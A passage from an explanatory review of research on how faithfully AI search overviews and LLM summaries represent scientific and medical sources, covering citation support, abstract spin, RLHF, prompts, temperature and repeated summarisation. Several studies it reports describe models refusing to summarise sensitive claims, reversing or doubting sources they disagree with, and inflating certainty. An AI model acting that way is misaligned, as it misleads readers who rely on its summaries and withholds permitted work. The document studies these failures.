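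Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, ran a test of its own for the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, and a newer version of its classifier. The three studies gave very different results:

| Study | Questions | What the checker compared each claim with | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, mostly on sport and entertainment | Every page the Overview cited | 89% (health: 95%) |
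| Oumi | Short factual questions | The passages that the links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after correction |

Agnoli and colleagues think their result is lower than Xu and colleagues' because they used harder questions and a different checker. The amount of text that could count as support for a claim probably matters too. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview, and the median Overview cited eight pages. This fairly tests whether Google's system had evidence for the claim, but the stricter tests are closer to what readers do when they click the link beside a sentence and look for its content there.

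### Correct answers without support

The New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that Overviews became more accurate but less well supported by their links between October 2025 and February 2026, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to the newspaper, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

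*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, qualifies these last two figures. The newspaper describes an analysis of 4,326 searches, but the comparison between the two versions of Gemini rests on the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews and citations both times. The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 Overviews, not just the correct ones. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%. Both calculations show an increase, but the evidence for it is thinner than the newspaper article suggests.

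A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that the study "has serious holes", saying that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's own corrected version. That answers the complaint about errors, but not the complaint that the questions differ from real searches. Oumi sells the technology behind its checker, so it has an interest in the result.

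Agnoli and colleagues also found no link between how well citations supported an Overview and how accurate it was. GPT-4.1 graded each Overview against criteria written by doctors, and Overviews whose citations supported them scored no better than the rest. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from its training, and may even write the answer before looking for matching pages, or that the pages may be out of date. They could not determine which of these explanations was correct.

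Even readers who care only whether an answer is right need citations, because they have no other way to find the wrong answers. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful statement to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews contained such a statement. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Overviews for high-risk questions were also the most likely to have no links (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions), although the difference was smaller for short questions.

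### Medical checks and news investigations

Earlier medical research on chatbots found similar problems. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a tool called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources in a chatbot's answer support its medical statements. They concluded that LLMs were significantly limited in their ability to produce trustworthy medical references, and doctors who independently assessed the answers reached similar results. According to Peng and Feng's summary of the study, even when a model had retrieved pages before answering, a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the answer. Those models are now old, but Agnoli and colleagues found the same weakness in Google's system in September 2026.

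*Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (a condition of the penis), describes citations that named one source but linked to another. In some cases, the linked page did contain the information. An automated check of the link would accept these citations, but a doctor who looked up the named source would not find the information there.

Journalists have concentrated on whether the advice is safe. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that an Overview had wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, a search for the normal range for liver blood tests produced a mass of numbers that did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A reader with serious liver disease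 could have concluded from those numbers that they were well.

Nine days after the first article, Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had since removed some of its health summaries. The company had described Overviews as "helpful" and "reliable". According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026), Google told the newspaper that it does not comment on individual removals but works on broad improvements.

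Reporters look for bad cases, so a newspaper investigation cannot show how common they are. The liver example is still useful because a citation check might have missed the error. Every number could have appeared on a linked page and still been wrong for the patient, because the summary didn't say which patients the numbers applied to.

### A tool built for scientific papers

The best evidence that AI can cite science properly comes from OpenScholar, a system that Ai2 developed with the University of Washington. It retrieves relevant passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer that cites them. *Nature* published a study of the system in February 2026.

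Sixteen people with PhD-level expertise compared OpenScholar's answers to scientific questions with answers written by experts. They found OpenScholar's answers more helpful about 50% to 70% of the time, according to Nature Asia (2026), the publisher's press office. ChatGPT's answers beat the experts' in only 31% of cases, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

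Length explains some of the preference for OpenScholar's answers over the experts'. Those answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, while the experts' averaged 424. The paper attributes the advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. Experts might have won more often with another thousand words, and a preference for the fuller answer is little evidence of whether its citations support its claims.

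The citation results are therefore more relevant than the preferences. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, a university guide to the tool, describes the tool's citation accuracy as on par with human experts', whereas GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o is now a weak baseline. More recent commercial systems invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, which suggests that much of the gap has closed, although the two figures come from different tests.

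Matching experts is an achievement, and it shows that the failures in Google's Overviews are not inevitable. A system that can cite only papers in its own library is unlikely to invent one. But it can still cite a paper that supports less than the sentence claims, or miss an important study behind a paywall. The developers say that such systems cannot fully automate literature reviews.

### Why a working link can hide the problem

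Anyone who clicks a dead link can see that it's broken, but a working link to a page on the right subject looks like confirmation because the headline names the right drug and disease. Readers have to study the page closely to discover that it qualifies the finding with "may", or that the study tested a different dose, and the page may be long, technical or behind a paywall. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes this much effort, citations alone can act as a "stopping cue", so that people take the link as a sign that somebody has already checked.

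In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

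In *Search Arena* (2025), people chose between answers from LLMs with web search. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of their choices). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, which suggests that few people had read them. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, did prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations, so some readers can tell the difference, at least when they have come to compare answers about research.

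According to figures from Onweller and colleagues, a reader who followed a citation in one of GPT-5.4's reports had a slightly less than even chance of finding the claim in the cited source. This weakens Spitale and Germani's argument that links make a short summary safer, though they do want AI tools to report how often cited sources support the claims.

Even doctors may check whether a cited source is reputable without checking whether it supports the summary. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said looking at an LLM's references gave them a sense of security. One preferred Perplexity, an AI search tool, because it shows its sources. A doctor who recognises a good journal in the list knows the source is reputable, but still has to open the article to learn whether it contains the claim.

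## Why models overstate findings, and what prompts, settings and newer models change

If readers seldom open the sources, they depend on the model to state the claim correctly. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why it may overstate the claim instead. The source may already overstate the finding, the model may have learned confident phrasing from journalism and abstracts, shortening may remove the conditions under which the finding holds, and training on human ratings may have rewarded confident-sounding answers. More than one of these could affect the same summary.

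### Sources that already overstate the finding

A model given only the abstract often starts from a stronger claim than the one in the paper's discussion. Thelwall compared eight journals, using between 193 and 2,955 articles from each, and found stronger claims in abstracts than in discussions in six of them, on subjects from agronomy and electronics to healthcare. The strongest wording was sometimes in the conclusions instead of the abstract, and the humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

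Thelwall used a model as the rater because he wanted to know how an LLM, rather than a person, would interpret the text. But he did not ask it to write answers from the abstracts alone, so the study does not show whether doing so would have made its answers more confident.

Abstracts can also make causal claims that their studies don't support. Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, can rarely establish a cause by themselves. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a classifier to check 81,132 abstract conclusions and found a causal claim in 31% of them. A conclusion counted if it had at least one causal sentence, and some of the claims may have been justified.

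Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results warrant, for example by drawing attention away from a disappointing main result. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin misleads LLMs. They used 30 abstracts that presented cancer treatments favourably even though the trials had found no significant benefit on their main outcomes. Another team had written a version of each abstract without the spin for an earlier experiment on doctors and medical researchers. In one pair, a breast cancer treatment had not significantly delayed the disease compared with another treatment (p = 0.43). The original abstract called it "at least as effective" as the other treatment, and the rewritten one called it "not more effective".

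Yun and colleagues had 22 LLMs rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated a treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The human experts in the earlier experiment had rated it only 0.71 points higher. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than that, even those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could tell whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time.

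Plain-language summaries also kept the spin. Three LLMs that read only the summaries rated treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract had been spun. These gaps closely matched those for the abstracts themselves, but Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries added to the spin. No lay readers rated the summaries, and the models are now several generations old.

Spin in abstracts helps explain why readers get an inflated idea of a treatment, because a summary can repeat that spin and still be faithful to the abstract. But the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee collected made broader claims than the abstracts they summarised, so the models must have added that breadth.

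### Habits learned from other writing

An LLM writes what its training has made likely, so its wording may drift from the source towards more common phrasing. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how models pick up gender or racial bias. Scientists often generalise beyond their evidence, and a model trained on their papers may do the same. Du and colleagues suggest that training text often leaves out hedges for simplicity.

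Belem and colleagues propose that models learn the conventions of each genre, such as the bold claims of science journalism or radiologists' standard phrases for different degrees of doubt. A model may then write with the genre's usual confidence, regardless of the source's wording. The researchers also suggest that a model's training data probably included many general scientific claims, which gives it familiar wording for them, but no information about a particular patient's lungs.

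The earlier results only partly fit these ideas. Models changed certainty most when rewriting science as news, but they changed it far more often than real journalists did.

Another possibility is that a model strengthens the claims it already treats as true and weakens the rest. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and turned the answers into a score for how strongly the model supported it. They then compared these scores with how much more or less certain each claim became when the model rewrote it. The correlation was about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is too weak to explain the changes, and it is slightly negative, whereas this explanation predicts a positive correlation.

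Prior belief matters much more when a model strongly rejects a claim. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presented as the conclusions of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accepted and the other made a conflicting claim, such as health misinformation. Every model summarised the conflicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries added doubt or reported the opposite of what the document said, and some models refused the task.

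These two results are compatible. Most published findings are not ones a model would reject outright, so whether it accepts a finding may have little to do with how it rewrites that finding. Zahraei and colleagues also had no category for summaries that made a claim stronger, so a model could score almost perfectly on the claims it accepted while still overstating some of them.

### Pressure to shorten

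Shortening accounts for only part of the rise in certainty, since Belem and colleagues also found it in news rewrites about as long as the original. Asking for a news style still had a significant effect on certainty in a statistical model that controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the LLM used.

These tests covered single sentences, though, so they may understate the effect of shortening in ordinary use. A model has to cut far more to reduce a ten-page article to a paragraph than to rewrite a sentence.

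### Training on people's ratings

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike expressions of doubt, the main model learns to leave them out.

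The most direct evidence for this comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. When answering questions, the base version and the version trained on example answers both expressed doubt more often than they stressed certainty. The RLHF version did the opposite, and LLaMA 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

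The researchers then tested an open reward model on the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. The human ratings behind the reward model showed a similar but weaker pattern, with expressions of doubt in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected answers, so the raters were biased against doubt rather than in favor of emphatic certainty.

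That fits the hospital records studied by Du and colleagues, where the usual error was deleting the hedge, which left a plain statement. Readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty.

But the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and they were answering questions, not rewriting a text that already expressed doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that RLHF and related training still worsen calibration. One reason it gives is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. However, calibration is separate from faithfulness to a source.

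Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training for helpfulness could explain why newer models made broader claims. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, generalised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model, and being a preview does not mean that OpenAI had trained it less on ratings.

Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on what the raters reward:

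- In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, on preferences supplied by an AI judge. The number of hedges in its answers rose from 1,874 to 4,263 across three tests.
- *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals. The base version of Qwen3.5 spotted 19.0% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, and the version trained to follow instructions spotted 19.2%. Their excessive optimism must have had some other source.
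- Zahraei and colleagues followed open models through each stage of training. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the gap in faithfulness between accepted and rejected claims was 4.2 points after training on examples and 31.2 points after training on preferences. In a separate run, the researchers changed the preference data to favour faithful summaries of rejected claims, and the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

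The last result comes closest to a causal experiment on summaries. It shows that preference data can change how faithfully a model reports a source, but it concerns claims that models tend to reverse or refuse to repeat, rather than ordinary findings that they exaggerate.

No study found so far isolates the cause of overstatement. A study could test for it by having versions of one model from each stage of training summarise the same ordinary findings, then counting the changes in scope and certainty. If the base version overstated as much as the final one, human ratings could not be the main cause.

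### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. The "accuracy" prompt, which told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The "systematic" prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

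Models varied widely around this average. The table shows, for each model, how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
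| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

DeepSeek's count almost doubled, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 8. GPT-4 Turbo's barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. The systematic prompt helped LLaMA 3.3 but made DeepSeek much worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have backfired in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, though they did not test this and warn against treating models too much like people. The prompt also used the word "inaccuracies" without specifying that a change of tense or a missing patient group counts as one. That could explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it did harm.

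More specific instructions have worked better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The first two reduced the number of changes in certainty, but most of the remaining changes still increased it. After the third was added, increases and decreases were about equally common. With all three, the share of rewrites that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style sentences.

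The instruction removed the bias but left about 40% of the sentences changed, so it does little to help a patient who reads only one summary.

Some of that 40% is probably noise, so the true figure may be somewhat lower, though not close to zero. When the researchers tested an early version of their AI judge on 100 pairs of sentences written to express nearly the same certainty, it reported a difference in 13.

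Du and colleagues tested a similar "guarded" prompt on hospital records, instructing the models to use only information in the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. For the conditions each model mentioned, the table shows the percentage that kept their original level of certainty and the percentage that became definite statements.

| Model and reader | Kept, basic prompt | Kept, guarded prompt | Made definite, basic | Made definite, guarded |
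|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for doctors | 43.3 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for doctors | 45.6 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, for doctors | 44.4 | 56.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 39.0 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, for patients | 37.8 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 34.4 |

The guarded prompt helped in every case, by 7 to 19 percentage points. It also made the models mention more of the conditions in the record. Of the conditions marked in the records, Claude's summaries for doctors reported about 24% at the right level of certainty with the basic prompt and about 42% with the guarded one. The gains were smaller in the versions for patients.

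Writing for patients may not always make a model's summaries less faithful. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarised clinical trials for three kinds of reader, and no audience received consistently more faithful summaries than another. However, one person scored only 51 pairs of texts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Asking a model to look for spin before it answers can also help. When Yun and colleagues asked models to decide whether an abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment, the average effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the models whether the abstract contained spin reduced the effect only to 1.94. Asking first helped less on a larger set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields. The team did not test whether the same prompt would also produce better summaries.

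A checklist can help a model check a rewrite. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested four models on comparing passages with altered versions in which one sentence made a different claim, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" instead of "roughly 1.5 percent". When the rest of the passage had also been reworded, the models wrongly approved between 23% and 79% of the altered versions. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash classified a change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved it.

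Kaliutau then told the models to check each claim's qualifications, frequency, scope and certainty. Three now approved at most one altered passage each, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, approved 19 of 80. The test did not include good paraphrases of whole passages, so the checklist might also lead models to reject good ones.

Telling models to be faithful to a source can make some of them less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report their source faithfully and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. Most improved, but five got worse. Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a false claim accurately and then added a separate note of disagreement, which the researchers counted as faithful. The instruction ruled out such notes, and Gemma's score fell by 26 points on some topics.

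Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. The instruction would probably lower a model's score on their measure, but the later survey on generics suggests that many lay readers would hardly notice the change.

### Why a temperature of zero helped in one study and hurt in another

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely word, which engineers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it sometimes chooses a less likely one.

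Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they advise using 0 when the stakes are high. Belem and colleagues found the reverse for certainty. Compared with a temperature of 1, greedy decoding (equivalent to a temperature of 0) increased the changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the extra changes made claims more certain.

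The two teams measured different things. If a model changes "may have reduced" to "reduced", the claim becomes more certain but no broader on Peters and Chin-Yee's scale, because it is still in the past tense. If the model changes "may have reduced" to "may reduce", the claim becomes broader but keeps its hedge. A lower temperature could make the first change more common and the second rarer.

The tasks also differed. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for a summary of an abstract, and the model was free to reuse the abstract's wording. Belem and colleagues asked for single sentences, and either told the model not to copy phrases or asked it to write in the style of a newspaper.

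A temperature of 0 exaggerates whatever a model already tends to do. Suppose a model gives "shows" a probability of 60% and "suggests" 40%. At a temperature of 1, it writes "suggests" in about four rewrites out of ten, but at 0 it always writes "shows". If the likeliest words are the paper's own, the same setting keeps the summary close to the source. This would explain both results, but neither team tested it.

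The studies also used different models, with those in Belem and colleagues' study dating from late 2024 to 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature only for models they accessed directly, and they collected 400 summaries at a temperature of 0. The higher temperatures used for comparison also differed between the studies. Scoring the same summaries for both scope and certainty at several temperatures could settle the question.

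Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee accuracy. Du and colleagues used that setting throughout, and their models still presented many possible diagnoses as definite. Liu and colleagues tried three temperatures when comparing human and AI summaries, but their raters judged qualities such as coherence, not the strength of the claims. Most chatbot users cannot change the temperature.

### Larger and newer models

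Belem and colleagues repeated two of their tests with larger models from three companies. The table shows the percentage of sentences that became more or less certain when a model rewrote scientific findings as news or paraphrased radiology sentences. The "less certain" figures are the published totals minus the "more certain" figures.

| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | Radiology, more certain | Radiology, less certain |
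|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The clearest improvement is in Claude's news writing, where upward changes in certainty fell from 49.6% in the smallest model to 31.7% in the largest. In the same task, GPT-5.4 changed certainty slightly more often than GPT-5.4 nano, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. Gemini 3.5 Flash made fewer changes than Flash-Lite, but a larger share of them were upward. In radiology, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

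These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. The larger Claude and Gemini models were also later releases, so their training may have differed in other ways. GPT-5.4 mini was both one of the models tested and the judge, which might have favoured it, but an older classifier that is not this kind of LLM ranked the three GPT models in the same order.

Larger models did worse at summarising claims they reject. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, the gap in faithfulness was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion. When the researchers told the larger model to reason step by step before summarising, its gap grew to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap with a direct request (32.3 points), and it often refused to summarise sensitive topics. Earlier Claude models had stayed closest to their sources in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so a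 good record on ordinary medical abstracts does not guarantee faithful summaries of disputed claims.

No published test seems to have measured whether summaries by models released since then change the scope or certainty of findings. The closest is Liao and colleagues' study of defensive writing, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but tested how models revise and draft papers, not how they summarise them.

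## What happens when AI summaries are summarised and republished

A single rewrite can broaden a finding or delete a hedge. Once the new version is online, another model may summarise it, and the changes could add up, cancel out or stop after the first step. Researchers have only recently begun to test this with LLMs. The best evidence of how much a scientific claim can change in real publications still comes from text written by people.

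### How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 766 English-language articles that might discuss the claim, of which 242 did. He copied out every relevant statement, recorded its citations, and classed each one as supportive, neutral or critical. This gave him a network of 675 citations up to October 2007. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

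Four of the most influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported experiments that supported the claim. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent teams examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Later authors mostly ignored this evidence, and 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones. The same well-known laboratory had also written two of the six neglected papers, so loyalty to it doesn't explain the gap.

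The claim spread in large part through review articles. Greenberg counted "citation paths", the routes a reader could follow from one paper to the next through their references, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group. The reviews contained no new data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21.

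Some authors also changed the claims they cited. One early paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage to the muscle, though nobody had done an experiment in between to settle the matter. In another case, researchers had found no trace of the protein's precursor in three of five patients, and only in a "few fibres" in the other two. Three papers cited this result in support of the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

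Greenberg studied one claim in one specialty, so his figures don't show how often this happens, and he didn't test whether the claim was true. But his network shows two ways of distorting a literature that are easy to confuse. Authors can misreport a source, or they can report it accurately and leave out the sources that disagree. Even an LLM that summarised the four reviews without error would have passed on the same one-sided picture. Most experiments with LLMs test only for misreporting.

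### Five paraphrases in a row

In a transmission chain, each rewriter works only from the previous version, as in the game of telephone. When researchers run these chains with LLMs, they usually give the same model the same instruction at every step. The model has no memory of earlier steps, so a detail left out of one version is lost from later ones unless the model happens to supply it again. The researchers then compare each version with the original.

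Belem and colleagues had each of their five models paraphrase every sentence five times in succession, working from its own previous output. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came at the first paraphrase, and the proportion of altered sentences then levelled off. With sentences from chest X-ray reports, the proportion that sounded more certain than the original kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, and the other models showed a similar upward trend. The proportion that sounded less certain stayed almost flat.

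This doubling is slower than simple accumulation would produce. Suppose each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of making any intact sentence sound more certain, and no later step reversed the change. After five steps, 0.8⁵ of the sentences, or about 33%, would be intact, and 67% would sound more certain. The observed 40% is only slightly more than the 36% this calculation gives for two steps.

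One likely reason is that some sentences are easier for a model to inflate than others. Only about half of the X-ray sentences expressed doubt, and a plain description such as "the heart is normal in size" has little doubt for a paraphrase to remove. If half of the sentences could not be inflated and the other half had a 40% chance of inflation at each step, one paraphrase would inflate 20% of all sentences and five would inflate 46%. Those numbers are invented, but they come much closer to the observed result.

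A model could also undo its own changes. Belem and colleagues compared every version with the original, so a sentence that gained certainty at the second step and lost it at the fourth would not count as changed at the fifth. From the second step onwards, the model is rewriting its own prose, which already uses the phrasing it tends to produce, so it may have less to change. That would also help explain why the scientific sentences levelled off so early.

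The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or why the results differed between the two kinds of text. Belem and colleagues point out that the X-ray sentences contained 4.84 expressions of certainty or doubt per 100 words and the scientific ones 1.54, so the models had more to remove from the X-ray sentences. The instructions for the two tasks also differed. A levelling-off is hard to interpret too, because the published figures count how many sentences changed and not by how much. A sentence that went from "may" to "probably does" and then to "does" would count once at each step, so the line on the graph would stay flat while the claim grew stronger.

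### A hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran far longer chains, with 100 steps per chain and 100 chains for each text. At each step, they told Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, to share "the important parts" of a message with the next AI agent.

One experiment measured the loss of facts by tracking 26 details in a 195-word news story, written for the test, about a city that planned to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. On average, about nine details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. By the end it was about 50 words long.

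| Kind of detail | Still present after 100 steps | Steps until half had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisation | 50% | More than 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations and durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |

Asking the model to write the last version for a human reader restored almost nothing that had been lost, as expected, since the model no longer had the original story.

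Durations and percentages were among the first details to go, and readers need both to judge a study. The dulaglutide trial's abstract, for example, gives a duration of 26 weeks, and many trials report results as percentages. But the source text in this experiment was an invented local news story, and some categories were tiny, since Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked only one place name and two hedges. The ranking is therefore a rough guide to what might happen to a medical abstract, where a model might well treat the dose as one of the important parts.

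They also interpret the loss of hedges as certainty inflation, but it doesn't quite show that. The story quoted a councillor's warning about the budget, and the story's claims disappeared about as fast as its hedges. If a summary dropped the whole warning, it omitted a doubt about the project but didn't change "likely to increase" to "will increase".

In a separate experiment that tested certainty directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts were intended to convey the same facts with very different degrees of confidence, from calling the benefit "speculative" to calling it a "mathematical fact". Their certainty scores began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the scores had all converged on about 4.4, with a gap of 0.6 between the highest and the lowest.

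The tentative texts became more confident and the overconfident ones became less so. This is compatible with the upward drift that Belem and colleagues found in X-ray reports. If a model pulls every text towards its own moderate tone, it will make a text more confident when it starts below that level and less confident when it starts above it. The effect is still harmful for science, because a reader who sees a pilot study and a large trial described in the same moderately confident tone can't tell which deserves more trust.

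Disagreement was often lost too. Another source text set out three views on how organisations should manage personal data. By the end of the chains, the texts contained fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59% still mentioned that every approach involved trade-offs. Sharing a text with other arguments seems to increase the loss. In a text about housing, the environmental argument kept 34% of its key ideas when it was passed on alone and 14% when it was passed on with three other arguments. A minor caveat in a medical review might be lost in the same way, though nobody has tested that.

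### What readers made of the final versions

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and showed them either original versions or ones that had been through the chain. For the library story, readers of the original answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly (81%), compared with 1.69 (42%) for readers of the final version.

The paper's table gives 3.49 instead of 3.24 for the original. The 3.49 appears to be misplaced, because the text gives it as the readers' average rating of whether the story contained enough information, and the table has a gap where that rating should be. The standard deviation printed beside it, 1.34, also suggests an error. On a test scored from 0 to 4, an average of 3.49 with that much spread would require practically everyone to get either all four answers right or none. The 3.24 also matches the 81% in the text,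 so it is the safer figure to use.

Recall fell mostly because the text had lost information, not because people remembered it less well. Of those who read the final version, only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create and 1% knew which councillor had opposed it, but 88% knew how many residents supported it.

Readers rated the chain's versions of the sweetener texts as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers were also more willing to share the rewritten versions, which could help them spread, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners.

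The recall test used the library story and the credibility ratings came from the sweetener texts, so the experiments didn't show that people learn less from a recirculated text while also trusting it more. Readers of the shortened library story noticed that something was missing and rated it as less informative. The sweetener originals were also oddly worded. Few people would trust a text that calls a health benefit a "mathematical fact", so some of the gain in credibility may just reflect a return to normal prose. A fairer test would start from a real abstract.

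### Chains that lose almost nothing

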